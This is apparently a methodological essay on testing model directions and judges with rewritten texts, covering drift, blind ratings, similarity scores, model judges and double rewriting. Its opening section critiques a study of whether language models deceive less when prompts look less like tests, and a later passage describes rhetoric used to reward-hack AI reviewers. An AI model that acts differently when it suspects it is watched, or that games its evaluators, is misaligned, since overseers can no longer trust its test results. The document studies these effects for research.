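*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) examines whether language models behave differently when a prompt looks less like a test. The researchers started with 371 role-playing scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each scenario seven times in the style of an ordinary user. An existing detector of evaluation awareness, built on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, then scored each version for how much it resembled ordinary use. The researchers kept the highest-scoring rewrite, or the original if no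 rewrite scored higher.

The average score rose from 0.056 to 0.073, a gain of 30%. The share of prompts above the detector's cutoff of 0.103 rose from 14.8% to 26.4%. Using these increases as evidence that the rewriting made the prompts more realistic is circular, because the selection rule prevents any prompt's score from falling. The average must therefore rise if any rewrite scores above its original, whatever the reason.

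A small amount of random variation could produce the whole gain. The highest of seven draws from a bell curve is on average 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, so a standard deviation of 0.013 between versions of the same prompt would give a gain of 0.017 even if rewriting had no average effect on the score. A standard deviation of 0.013 is less than a third of that between different prompts, which is about 0.045 if the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.056 and 14.8% of prompts above 0.103. It is unknown whether the versions of each prompt varied enough for this, and Claude's rewrites may well have raised the score on average too.

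Xiong and colleagues ran a control in which they altered sentences at random, and 15.1% of those prompts passed the cutoff. They take this to show that the gain came from targeted rewriting. But they did not select the control prompts for high scores, so the control differed from the rewrites in both how the sentences were altered and whether the prompts were selected. They also found that the gain grew with the number of versions and levelled off at around seven, but the maximum of a growing number of random draws follows a similar curve.

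A second problem with using the detector this way is that Claude's instructions asked for shorter text without lists, labels or other formatting. A detector that responded only to format would therefore score the same versions higher as one that recognised ordinary use. Since the score would rise with either detector, the rise doesn't show which kind this is.

The study's main results come from the models' answers and do not depend on the detector's score, so they are not circular. Across six models, deceptive answers fell by an average of 25.49 percentage points, while honest answers rose by 12.63 points and refusals by 12.82. Three other models classified the answers, and their labels agreed closely with those of two human raters on a sample of 500.

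These results are open to a different error, because the rewrites may have changed the task. In one scenario, the model plays an employee who has missed a deadline and wants to avoid the blame. When the manager asks what happened, Claude 4.1 Opus answered in character with an invented technical problem. In the rewrite, a user describes the same situation and asks what to tell the manager, and Claude recommended honesty. Claude was writing dialogue for a fictional liar in the first case and advising someone who was considering a lie in the second. A model could give both answers without any view on whether someone was testing it.

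This change was deliberate. Claude's instructions were to turn the scenario into the narrator's own account and end it with a question such as "what should I say when ...?" The other printed examples follow the same pattern, with an athlete who has failed a drug test and an employee who wants to spread rumours about a colleague. The change would explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 12 of the original prompts and 95 of the rewrites, since a model may be willing to voice a dishonest character but not to help a user deceive a sports committee.

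Xiong and colleagues checked their rewrites more thoroughly than the other three studies did. A language model listed the changes, and the researchers then read all 371 rewrites to confirm that each matched the original intent. But an auditor could reasonably approve the deadline rewrite, because it keeps both the facts and the wish to avoid blame. It changes the model's part in the situation, which comparing the character's intentions would not reveal.

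They also found that, in the larger models, prompts with bigger gains in score were more likely to switch from a deceptive answer to an honest one or a refusal. This link is real, because the selection rule did not use the answers. But the versions that most completely turned a role-play into a request for advice may have had both the highest scores and the largest changes in behaviour. The correlation is therefore compatible with awareness of evaluation, but also with the detector and the models all responding to the change of task.

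Models that lie in a role-play often give honest advice, or no advice, when a user describes the same situation. The deception rate in a role-play benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how they would answer that user, and this conclusion doesn't depend on either explanation.

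## Which checks on the rewritten text can detect drift?

A researcher can detect drift by having people grade how strongly each original and each rewrite expresses the concept, without telling them which is which. Similarity scores and model judges cost less than human graders, but they often miss changes in strength.

### Blind ratings on two scales

For the sarcasm example, the researcher would mix the informal originals with their formal rewrites and have several people rate each text on two scales:

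- **Strength:** how sarcastic the text is, on the same scale from 0 to 10 as before.
- **Typicality:** how closely it resembles the sarcasm that the rater usually comes across, also from 0 to 10.

Raters shouldn't know who or what wrote a text, because that knowledge changes their judgments. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, gave 556 people pairs of passages, one by the writer Raymond Queneau and one by GPT-4, and asked which better matched a given style. People chose GPT-4's passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when the researchers swapped them. When 13 language models did the same task, the share of choices for GPT-4's passage rose from 29.8% to 64.1%.

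If every formal post is a rewrite, raters will soon notice, even with the labels removed. To prevent this, the researcher can add formal sarcastic texts by human writers, as well as plain posts in both styles. Showing each rater only one version of a post also helps, because someone who sees both may start judging how faithful the rewrite is instead of how sarcastic it is.

The style may still affect the ratings. The change that raters report is

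rated change = Δc + (average error on formal texts − average error on informal texts)

If a rater takes a point off formal texts because they lack emoticons, a faithful formal rewrite will look less sarcastic than its original. Scoring every text one point too high does no harm, because the error cancels when the two scores are compared. Where the writers of the human-written texts have rated their own sarcasm, as in the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, comparing their ratings with the raters' scores is a partial check for style bias. Raters who score below the writers on formal texts but not on informal ones are probably reacting to the style.

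### What each kind of drift does to the ratings

Suppose five posts have strengths of 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9. The table shows how several rewriters might affect those strengths. A rank correlation of 1 means the posts keep their order, and 0 means the new order is unrelated to the old one.

| Effect of the rewriter | New strengths | Mean | Standard deviation | Rank correlation with originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
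| Keeps the sarcasm | 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Weakens every post by 2.5 | 0.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 6.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Halves each post's distance from 1 | 2, 3, 3.5, 4, 5 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Halves each post's distance from 6 | 4.5, 5.5, 6, 6.5, 7.5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Makes every post blatant | 9, 8, 10, 9, 9 | 9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

A lower mean indicates weakening. A narrower spread, often with a higher mean, suggests drift toward typical cases, but weakening can also narrow the spread, so the spread alone is ambiguous. The mean can also be misleading, since it stays at 6 when the rewriter weakens strong posts and strengthens mild ones.

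Typicality ratings help distinguish these cases. They would rise for the textbook version of the dry post about the council's bridge, while strength ratings alone might make that rewrite look like ordinary weakening.

Random disagreement between raters makes the spread and the order harder to interpret. Suppose a single rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the posts' true strengths have a standard deviation of 2. Two independent ratings of the same unchanged posts will have a correlation of only 0.64, and averages of three ratings will have a correlation of 0.84. Even if the rewriter preserves every post's strength, ratings of the rewrites can't be expected to correlate more strongly than this with ratings of the originals. The researcher should therefore compare the correlation between originals and rewrites with the correlation between two groups of raters who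 scored the same originals.

Measuring the mean change takes less effort. If the true change varies between posts with a standard deviation of 1 point, then 100 posts with three ratings per version give the mean to within about 0.3 points, with 95% confidence. That requires 600 ratings, which most studies can collect.

### Similarity scores can miss a change in strength

Researchers often check a rewrite by comparing its embedding with the original's, but the two can be almost identical even when the strength of the claims has changed a lot. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 machine-learning papers to sound more or less confident without changing their scientific content. The less confident versions contained 13.6 hedges, such as "may" or "appears", per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, but their average embedding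 similarity to the originals was still 0.998.

This change was deliberate, so it isn't drift. But if the concept under test were certainty, a similarity check would have missed a ninefold increase in hedging. One reason is that 57 to 80% of the matched sentences were unchanged, depending on the type of rewrite. A measure of factual consistency responded more, falling to 0.895.

Similarity can also be misleading for single sentences. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, compared "Global warming is real" with three other sentences, using a standard embedding model and a version that they had trained on hedged and negated sentences:

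| Meaning of the compared sentence | Standard model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming is certainly real | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| The evidence for global warming is too weak | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Global warming is a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |

The standard model placed the opposite claim closest to the original. Training corrected this, so a specialised similarity score might work for a particular concept, but someone would have to build and validate it.

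*Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (Inoshita, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1-mini toned down the emotion in 800 news texts by different amounts while keeping the facts. A classifier scored the texts' anger, fear and surprise before and after. The correlation between the fall in this score and the similarity of the two versions was about −0.04. Inoshita concludes that a rewriter can reduce emotion without sacrificing meaning. The correlation also means that similarity gave almost no indication of how much the emotion had changed. Errors in the classifier may have lowered the correlation, but probably not from a high value to nearly zero.

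Similarity scores can also penalise a faithful rewrite for changing the style. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) shows this with a purpose-built set of 500 rewrites. Some changed the style a lot and kept the content, while others changed the style less but introduced an error. Three people rated how well each rewrite preserved the content. The correlation between embedding similarity and their ratings was 0.01, compared with an average of 0.62 on older collections of rewrites by automatic systems.

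The new set was meant to be hard for similarity scores. But a rewrite test deliberately changes the style a lot, so the low figure may be the more relevant one.

### How reliable are model judges?

Pauli and colleagues also asked Llama 3 70B to rate content preservation, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with the human ratings. It did less well at rating how strongly a text expressed the requested style or attribute, such as politeness, with correlations of 0.63 on the same set and between 0.25 and 0.62 on five others. Rating the strength of sarcasm resembles this harder task.

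Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, used two model judges to check paraphrases. They wanted to know whether a model trained on another model's paraphrases picks up that model's preferences, so the paraphrases had to be faithful. GPT-4.1 nano paraphrased neutral sentences and sentences hostile to dolphins or eagles. GPT-4o-mini scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded those at 0.95 or below. GPT-5-mini then scored the paraphrases again:

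| | Neutral sentences | Hostile sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini accepted | 84–87% | 39–59% |
| GPT-5-mini rejected, of those accepted | 1.8–2.0% | 1.1–2.1% |
| GPT-5-mini accepted, of those rejected | 8–9% | 36–52% |
| Rank correlation between the two sets of scores | 0.46–0.56 | 0.46–0.62 |

The rejection rate of about 2% covers only the paraphrases that GPT-4o-mini had accepted. Across all paraphrases, these figures imply that the judges disagreed on about 3% of the neutral ones and 16 to 33% of the hostile ones. Some of the disagreement on hostile sentences may come from the instructions, because only GPT-5-mini's prompt for those sentences specifically penalised softened language.

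The rank correlations are modest for measuring small differences in strength. They may be low partly because many scores were close to 1. The scores also combined meaning with fluency, stray symbols and unwanted comments, so they didn't measure any one concept alone.

Gisler and colleagues read the hostile paraphrases by models told to love the animal, in cases where GPT-5-mini had overruled GPT-4o-mini. Of the 45 about dolphins, 7 had softened or reversed the original, as had 2 of the 23 about eagles. One changed dolphins "competing violently for mates" to "passionately vying for mates", and GPT-4o-mini had scored it above 0.95. These altered paraphrases were under 0.5% of those accepted, but the count leaves out any softening that both judges missed, and the study had no human validation that could have found it.

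### Judges that make the same mistakes

The paraphraser and both judges in that study were OpenAI models. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, models from one family often have similar training data and gaps in knowledge, so a judge may overlook the errors that a related model tends to make. If a rewriter turns an understated remark into "Oh, how wonderful", a related judge may well accept the rewrite as faithful.

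Choosing a judge from another company may not solve this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how often model judges make the same mistakes when choosing the better of two responses. They converted the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the main group of ten judges, the correlation between judges' errors (ρ) was 0.21, so the group provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. For three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, ρ was 0.56, equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Between leading models and smaller open-weight models, the error correlation was 0.07. A mixed group may therefore be more informative, though the smaller models were also less accurate. These judges chose between responses, and the correlations could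 be different for sarcasm ratings.

Model judges may also use the rating scale differently from people. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), they tended to give lower ratings than human raters, possibly because they avoided the top levels. Such a judge could underestimate drift toward blatant sarcasm. If the sarcasm in the posts rises from 6 to 9 but the judge rarely gives a rating above 8, the measured increase will be about 2 points at most.

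A model judge is still useful if people rate a sample of the same texts, because the researcher can then compare the judge's errors on formal and informal texts. This comparison matters more than the judge's overall accuracy. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) illustrates this with simulated annotators. Random errors shrank a true effect of 1.0 to about 0.62. Two annotators with systematic errors distorted the effect even more, although they performed better overall.

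### Filters can create the drift they are meant to prevent

Many studies discard rewrites that no longer clearly express the concept. Like any yes-or-no label, this filter misses changes in how strongly a rewrite expresses the concept. A strict filter also removes subtle examples.

Suppose the originals have strengths of 3, 5, 7 and 9 in equal numbers. The rewriter is faithful on average, but half of its rewrites come out one point stronger than the original and half one point weaker. The filter keeps only rewrites with a strength of 6 or more:

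| Original | Possible rewrites | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2, 4 | none |
| 5 | 4, 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 6, 8 | 6, 8 |
| 9 | 8, 10 | 8, 10 |

The surviving rewrites have a higher mean than the originals (7.6 versus 6) and a smaller standard deviation (1.5 versus 2.2). Drift toward typical cases would produce the same pattern, but this rewriter does not tend to strengthen anything.

Direction B from the earlier example has a = 0.6 and b = 2. If the researcher compares the surviving rewrites with all the originals, the average projection on B falls by 2 − 0.6 × 1.6 = 1.04, about half the true surface effect. Comparing each rewrite with its own original removes most of this error. The originals of the surviving rewrites average 7.4, so the remaining gain is 0.2 and the projection falls by 2 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.88. This gain remains because the filter is more likely to pass rewrites that happened to come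 out stronger. The paired result also covers only the posts that passed, so it gives little information about subtle sarcasm.

A filter can shift a dataset in the other direction if strong examples are harder to rewrite. GPT-4o-mini rejected far more of the hostile paraphrases than the neutral ones, so applying the same filter to a mixture of the two would have made it less hostile.

Filters vary in how much they change the difficulty of the data. *FaithLens* (2025) reports that a filter for correct labels can keep too many easy examples. *PADMÉ* (2026) found little change in difficulty after filtering pairs of synthetic examples. The annotators' average confidence rose by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2. Their majority vote matched the intended label on just 14 of 36 pairs that one stage of the filter rejected, so that stage was removing many bad examples.

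Filtering is therefore often worthwhile, but the researcher should rate the rewrites before and after filtering to tell whether a change in strength came from the rewriter or the filter.

### Reading the rewrites

Checking specific details can find errors that a general score misses. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) examined 400 paraphrases of 200 questions, which included maths word problems. Qwen3-4B, which wrote the paraphrases, was told to preserve every number and the structure of the problem. In 13 paraphrases the numbers differed from the original but expressed equivalent quantities, such as "10 years" for "a decade".

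Some of these changes made the question easier. A problem about someone who had "five pen pals and stopped writing to two" became one about "the remaining 3", so the reader no longer has to subtract. The answer is the same, but a direction for multi-step reasoning could correctly give the paraphrase a lower score. The audit compared numbers, so it would have missed any simplification that left the numbers unchanged.

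It also found several problems unrelated to meaning. Six paraphrases stopped mid-sentence, and for 138 questions the model produced the same paraphrase twice. The model returned eight of the 50 maths word problems unchanged. An unchanged text has no change in projection, so including it in a rewrite test makes the surface effect look smaller than it is.

Human reviewers can also find faults in the pairs used to build directions. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) reports a review of 180 pairs of texts covering 17 concepts, including sarcasm. One text in each pair was supposed to express the concept and the other to lack it, and several language models had agreed on the labels. Based on 540 ratings by 31 people, only 66% of the pairs counted as clean.

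Fourteen concepts, including sarcasm, did reasonably well, but moral valence, causation and deception did not. None of the ten pairs for moral valence was clean, because the texts that should have been morally neutral were morally bad, so they still expressed the concept at its opposite end.

A linear detector separates good from bad as easily as moral from neutral, so high accuracy would not have revealed the mistake. The same confusion can affect strength ratings, so raters need to know whether 0 means the concept is absent or its opposite is present.

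### Why the tested direction cannot measure its own drift

Using the tested direction to estimate concept strength would save the cost of raters, but it would guarantee a verdict of invariance. If the observed change in projection is Δp, the direction's own estimate of the drift is Δp/a. Removing the supposed effect of drift then gives

estimated surface effect = Δp − a × (Δp/a) = 0

The result is zero for every direction, including one that responds only to style. Another direction built from the same texts is not a safe substitute, because it may respond to the same wording.

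### Rating errors and later adjustments

A researcher can also use strength ratings to separate the effect of drift on the projections from the effect of style. One way is to fit a straight line that predicts each post's change in projection from its change in rated strength, and take the predicted change for a post with no change in rated strength as the effect of style. Random errors in the ratings flatten this line, so the adjustment removes too little of the effect of drift.

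Changes in rating are less reliable than the ratings themselves. In the earlier example, averages of three ratings had a reliability of 0.84, meaning that 84% of their variance came from real differences between posts. A change in rating contains the errors from both versions, which have a combined variance of 1.5. If the true changes have a standard deviation of 1, and so a variance of 1, the reliability of the change is only 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4.

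The fitted slope is then, on average, 40% of its true value. For the two directions from the earlier examples, the results would be:

| | Direction A, weakened sarcasm | Direction B, strengthened sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in strength | −2.5 | +3 |
| Observed change in projection | −2.5 | −0.2 |
| True slope | 1 | 0.6 |
| Fitted slope | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Estimated surface effect | −1.5 | −0.92 |
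| True surface effect | 0 | −2 |

The adjustment moves both estimates closer to the truth, but direction A still appears to depend on style, and direction B's dependence on style still appears weaker than it is. Using nine raters per text instead of three would raise the reliability of the change to 0.67 and reduce both errors.

Adding more posts would not reduce them, but it would make direction A's false dependence on style more statistically significant. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found the same problem in studies that adjust for an imperfectly measured variable. With large samples and moderately reliable measurements, the false positive rate approached 100% in some cases.

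## Does rewriting a text twice cancel the drift?

Adjusting for drift requires measuring it, and noisy ratings leave some of it in the result. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that avoids this measurement. The rewriter changes a text and then changes it back, and the researcher compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. If the rewriter makes the same unwanted changes both times, they cancel. In a rewrite test, this removes drift that happens only on the first pass, but not drift that continues on the second pass or depends on the style the rewriter is aiming for.

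### Single and double rewrites

Reber and colleagues developed the method for reward models, which developers use to score the quality of responses when training language models. A reward model may give long responses high scores because they are long or because they tend to be more helpful. To separate the two, a rewriter would need to change only a response's length, but in practice it changes other things too. For example, when GPT-4o shortened one film review, it also removed some stray HTML tags.

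Let W be 1 if a text has the attribute in question and 0 if it doesn't. R(y) is the score of text y, and Re(y, w) is a rewrite of y in which W equals w. For a text that starts with the attribute, there are two ways to estimate its effect on the score:

- **single rewrite:** R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))
- **double rewrite:** R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

The double-rewrite estimate replaces the original text with a version in which the rewriter has removed the attribute and then restored it. For texts that start without the attribute, the rewriter adds it and then removes it. The second pass costs little. Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to rewrite about 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o.

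### Why the errors cancel

The proof divides a text's properties into three groups: the attribute W, properties Z that the rewriter leaves unchanged (such as topic), and properties ξ that the rewriter may change by accident (such as punctuation). The proof then makes two assumptions.

The first is that the accidental changes have an additive effect, so that R = f(W, Z) + g(ξ). The second is that every rewrite draws a new ξ from the same distribution, whether the rewriter is adding or removing the attribute.

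Let m be the average of g(ξ) after a rewrite. A text that starts with the attribute, and with accidental properties ξ₀, then has these average scores:

- original: f(1, Z) + g(ξ₀)
- first rewrite: f(0, Z) + m
- second rewrite: f(1, Z) + m

Subtracting the first rewrite from the second leaves f(1, Z) − f(0, Z), the effect of the attribute. Subtracting the first rewrite from the original leaves the same effect plus g(ξ₀) − m, the error of the single rewrite. Because the effects add, the effect measured on the rewrites also applies to the original text. Under these assumptions, Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is correct on average and that its random error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of texts.

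The second assumption, that each rewrite draws its accidental properties afresh, is stronger than it may look because it means the second rewrite inherits none of them from the first. A rewriter that removes a little more sarcasm on every pass violates this assumption, even if it removes the same amount in both directions.

### Typos and vowels

To test the method, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute whose true effect they knew. They used whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should barely affect a reward model's score. They added typos only to the reviews that start with a vowel. The reward model gives lower scores to text with typos, and GPT-4o corrects typos without being asked.

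One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see some of my favorite stars", and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o changed it back to "It was great", the score stayed at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate for this review is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2, as if starting with a vowel lowered the score by two points. The double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

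Across the reviews, too, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the researchers planted more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

A second test used a sentiment classifier in place of the reward model and asked how the length of a review affects its score. The effect should again be close to zero. The researchers varied the correlation between length and sentiment in about 9,000 reviews, until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. A plain comparison of long and short originals followed this correlation closely. Both rewrite estimates stayed near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the correlation grew, while the double-rewrite estimate did not.

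GPT-4o's rewrites may have made positive reviews look more positive to the classifier and negative ones more negative, which could explain the negative trend. Shortening a long positive review would then raise its score, and lengthening a short negative one would lower its score, so both changes would look like a penalty for length. The rewrites could have drifted toward typical cases, although the classifier may just have been more confident about tidier text.

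These are good results, but typos are an easy case. GPT-4o corrects nearly all of them on the first pass, so the second pass has little left to correct, and it doesn't put the typos back. The test shows that double rewriting removes a one-off correction, but it provides little evidence about errors that continue on the second pass.

Reber and colleagues suggest that if errors didn't cancel, the estimate would change with correlations like the ones they planted. That check can miss an error that depends on the direction of rewriting. If the rewriter makes the same mistake whenever it adds the attribute, every estimate shifts by the same amount, whatever the correlation. In the two tests above, such an error would have shown up as a nonzero effect. A third test measured how helpfulness affects a reward model's scores. The true effect was unknown there, so a stable estimate could still have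 been wrong by a constant amount.

### Applying the method to a direction

The argument does not depend on what the score measures, so a projection can replace the reward. This extends the published method, and the numbers below are invented. Here the rewriter changes style, and drift is the rewrite error. Sarcasm, the concept the direction is supposed to represent, is one of the properties that should stay the same.

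Suppose the rewriter makes an informal sarcastic post formal and then makes the result informal again. The post's concept strength is c₀ at the start, c₁ after the first pass and c₂ after the second, and its projections are p₀, p₁ and p₂. In the linear model, the two estimates of the style coefficient b are

single rewrite: p₀ − p₁ = b + a(c₀ − c₁)

double rewrite: p₂ − p₁ = b + a(c₂ − c₁)

The second line no longer contains the original strength c₀, so it doesn't matter how much sarcasm the first pass removed or added, as long as the two rewrites are equally sarcastic.

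Direction A responds only to sarcasm (a = 1, b = 0). If the first pass weakens a post's sarcasm from 6 to 3.5 and the second leaves it at 3.5, both rewrites have a projection of 3.5. The double-rewrite estimate is then 0, which is correct, while the single rewrite gave a false effect of 2.5.

Direction B responds to both sarcasm and style (a = 0.6, b = 2). Suppose the first rewrite raises a post's sarcasm from 6 to 9 and the second leaves it at 9. The formal version then has a projection of 5.4 and the new informal version has one of 7.4. The difference is 2.0, which is the true effect of style. Comparing the formal version with the original post would have given only 0.2.

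Double rewriting can also remove errors that ratings of sarcasm would not reveal. If the rewriter adds a stock phrase such as "Oh, how wonderful" and the phrase is still there after the second rewrite, it raises both projections by the same amount, so its effect cancels in the difference between them.

### Drift that continues on the second pass

Now suppose the rewriter removes some sarcasm every time. The post's projection onto direction A falls from 6 to 3.5 when the post becomes formal, and from 3.5 to 2 when it becomes informal again. The single rewrite made informal style appear to raise the projection by 2.5. The double-rewrite estimate is 2 − 3.5 = −1.5, so informal style now appears to lower the projection, although the true effect is still zero.

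These are the results for both directions under several kinds of drift:

| Direction | Strength: original, formal, informal again | Single rewrite | Double rewrite | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 3.5, 3.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 6, 3.5, 2 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| A | 6, 3.5, 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| B | 6, 9, 9 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| B | 6, 9, 10 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 2 |
| B | 6, 3.5, 5 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2 |

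In every row the double rewrite is closer to the truth than the single one. This isn't guaranteed, because the second pass could cause more drift than the first. But if both passes follow the straight line that Perez and colleagues fitted to their rewriting chains, with a slope s between 0 and 1, the second pass drifts s times as much as the first. The double rewrite's error is then s times the single rewrite's, with the opposite sign. In the fall from 6 to 3.5 to 2, the drifts are 2.5 and 1.5, so s is 0.6.

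In a study of repeated paraphrasing by Wang and colleagues, converting a text back and forth between informal and formal style restored its earlier wording less closely than other kinds of rewriting did. The converted texts had an average similarity in wording of 0.65 to the version two passes earlier, compared with 0.80 for paraphrasing and 0.83 to 0.87 for the three other tasks. These figures measure only wording, so they don't show whether the sarcasm would also change.

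A researcher can check for continuing drift by running the test in both orders. If a formal post starts at 6 and weakens in the same way, its informal version has a strength of 3.5 and its second formal version has a strength of 2. Direction A's estimate for the effect of informal style is now 3.5 − 2 = +1.5, whereas the other order gave −1.5. Averaging over equal numbers of both kinds of post removes the error. A gap between the two orders suggests drift but doesn't prove it, because an attribute can affect texts that started with it differently from texts that didn't.

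Another option is to avoid the second pass and make both versions from the same original. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 120 machine-learning papers in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*. Two language models rewrote each paper in opposite directions, for instance making one version more formal and technical and the other plainer. Five models, including one of the two rewriters, reviewed the results. On average, the formal versions scored 0.142 points higher than the originals and the plain versions 0.034 points higher. Formality can't explain why both versions scored higher, so some of the increase presumably came from rewriting itself. The difference between the two versions, 0.108, is therefore a better estimate of the effect of formality than 0.142.

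Comparing two rewrites also helps when the originals have unusually high or low scores. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the papers and GPT-5 mini reviewed them, papers that GPT-5 mini had first scored at 4 or 5 gained 0.73 points in the formal version and 0.55 in the plain one, while those it had first scored at 8 or above lost 0.69 and 0.85. Much of this is probably regression to the mean, in which an extreme score tends to be followed by a less extreme one because part of it was luck. The same would happen to texts chosen for their high projections, and a researcher who compared them only with their rewrites could mistake the drop for a surface effect.

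### Drift that depends on the style

If the rewriter makes informal text more sarcastic than formal text, running the test in both orders doesn't help, and neither does starting from a common original. Suppose the rewriter's formal versions always score 3.5 for sarcasm and its informal ones 5. Direction A then appears to have a style effect of 1.5 in both orders, so averaging the two doesn't remove it. Direction B's style effect appears to be 2.9 instead of 2. If the formal versions were the more sarcastic ones, the error would lower the measured effects instead and could hide direction B's dependence on style.

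This kind of drift is plausible for sarcasm, because emoticons, interjections and capitals are informal and also signal irony. A rewriter asked for an informal version may well add a few, and some readers will find the result more sarcastic.

It can also be hard to notice. Suppose the post's value on direction A falls from 6 to 3.5 when the post becomes formal, and returns to exactly 6 when it becomes informal again. The round trip has restored the original, so the researcher may conclude that the rewriter is faithful. But the double-rewrite estimate is 6 − 3.5 = 2.5, the same false effect that the single rewrite gave.

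Raters therefore still need to check whether the formal and informal rewrites are equally sarcastic. This comparison has an advantage over comparing originals with rewrites, because a model wrote both texts and raters can't tell them apart by authorship. They may still judge formal text less sarcastic because of its style.

The two rewrites don't have to match exactly. *VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to study the biases of model judges, relies on checks that keep accidental changes small compared with the intended change. For direction B, a difference of half a point in sarcasm would shift the estimate by 0.3, which is tolerable when the style effect is 2. For direction A, the error would be 0.5, which would still create a false effect, but one much smaller than 2.5.

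### The result describes the rewritten texts

Even when the drift cancels, the comparison is between two model-written texts. The original posts may have been more sarcastic, more varied or less tidy. The result applies to them only if style has the same effect however sarcastic a post is, which is the additive assumption.

Suppose instead that informal style strengthens the direction's response to sarcasm:

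p = 0.6c + (c × s)/3

Changing the style of the original posts, which have a strength of 6, has an effect of 2. If the rewriter raises their strength to 9 and keeps it there, the double-rewrite estimate is 3. That is correct for posts with a strength of 9 but 50% too high for the original posts, which the researcher wanted to study. Averaging activations over tokens can cause a similar problem, because extra words dilute a very sarcastic post more than a mild one.

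Rewriting a text twice can also exaggerate the attribute being changed. One example from Reber and colleagues is a question about whether someone wanted to fold clothes so that they were "always the same size" or "perfectly square". After GPT-4o made the question positive and then negative, the clothes were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". The original was neutral, so there was no negative sentiment to restore, and Reber and colleagues treat this as a case where the attribute is poorly defined. A rewriter asked to restore a mildly informal style could similarly exaggerate it. The estimate would then reflect a larger change in style than the one between the original posts and formal prose.

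A second rewrite cannot always restore what the first one removed. In another example, GPT-4o had to make a summary of anxiety treatments less helpful, and reduced it to "There are pills and talking." When it then had to make that sentence more helpful, it could only ask what the reader wanted to know about pills. The reward model scored the original 0.164, the first rewrite 0.047 and the second 0.040. For this text, the single-rewrite estimate is that helpfulness raises the score by 0.117, and the double-rewrite estimate is that it lowers the score by 0.007. The single-rewrite estimate is probably closer to the truth, because the second rewrite never restored the helpfulness. A dry joke that depends on one detail could be lost in the same way.

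*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives some indication that results from rewritten texts can differ from results on ordinary ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to study how five features of a response affect preferences. People's preference for lists was substantially stronger in the rewritten pairs than in a sample of ordinary training data, and their preference for jargon was weaker. Their preferences about length, vagueness and flattery differed little. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature may be more noticeable when the rewriter changes it in isolation. The two sets of texts also answered different questions, which could account for some of the gap.

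Rewriting a text twice can cancel drift most completely when the first rewrite removes nearly all of the concept. Toxicity quickly fell close to zero in the rewriting chains of Perez and colleagues, so a second rewrite would have little left to remove. A test of a toxicity direction would then compare a polite formal text with a polite informal one, and the result might not apply to the hostile comments a toxicity detector has to find.

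## Which comparisons of activations reveal each error?

Ratings can show that a rewrite removed 2.5 points of sarcasm, but not how much that loss changed the projection. Calculating that also requires the coefficient a, the change in projection per added point of sarcasm.

### Estimating a with a strength ladder

A strength ladder is a set of versions of the same text that differ in concept strength and share a style. For sarcasm, the researcher can keep the sarcastic sentence and change the situation before it:

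- The sun is out. Lovely day for a picnic.
- It has started to drizzle. Lovely day for a picnic.
- The marquee has just blown into the river. Lovely day for a picnic.

Raters might score these 0, 4 and 7. Anthropic's prompts that differ only in the dose of a painkiller work the same way.

The slope of the ladder gives the coefficient:

a = (average projection at the top − average projection at the bottom) / (average rating at the top − average rating at the bottom)

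Suppose informal posts have versions at strengths 3 and 9, and direction B's average projections for these versions are 3.8 and 7.4. Then a = (7.4 − 3.8)/(9 − 3) = 0.6. If the researcher groups the texts by intended version and not by rating, random rating errors cancel out as the number of posts grows, unlike when a line is fitted to individual posts.

The ladder settles both running examples:

| | Direction A | Direction B |
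|---|---|---|
| a, from the ladder | 1 | 0.6 |
| Rated change in strength after the formal rewrite | −2.5 | +3 |
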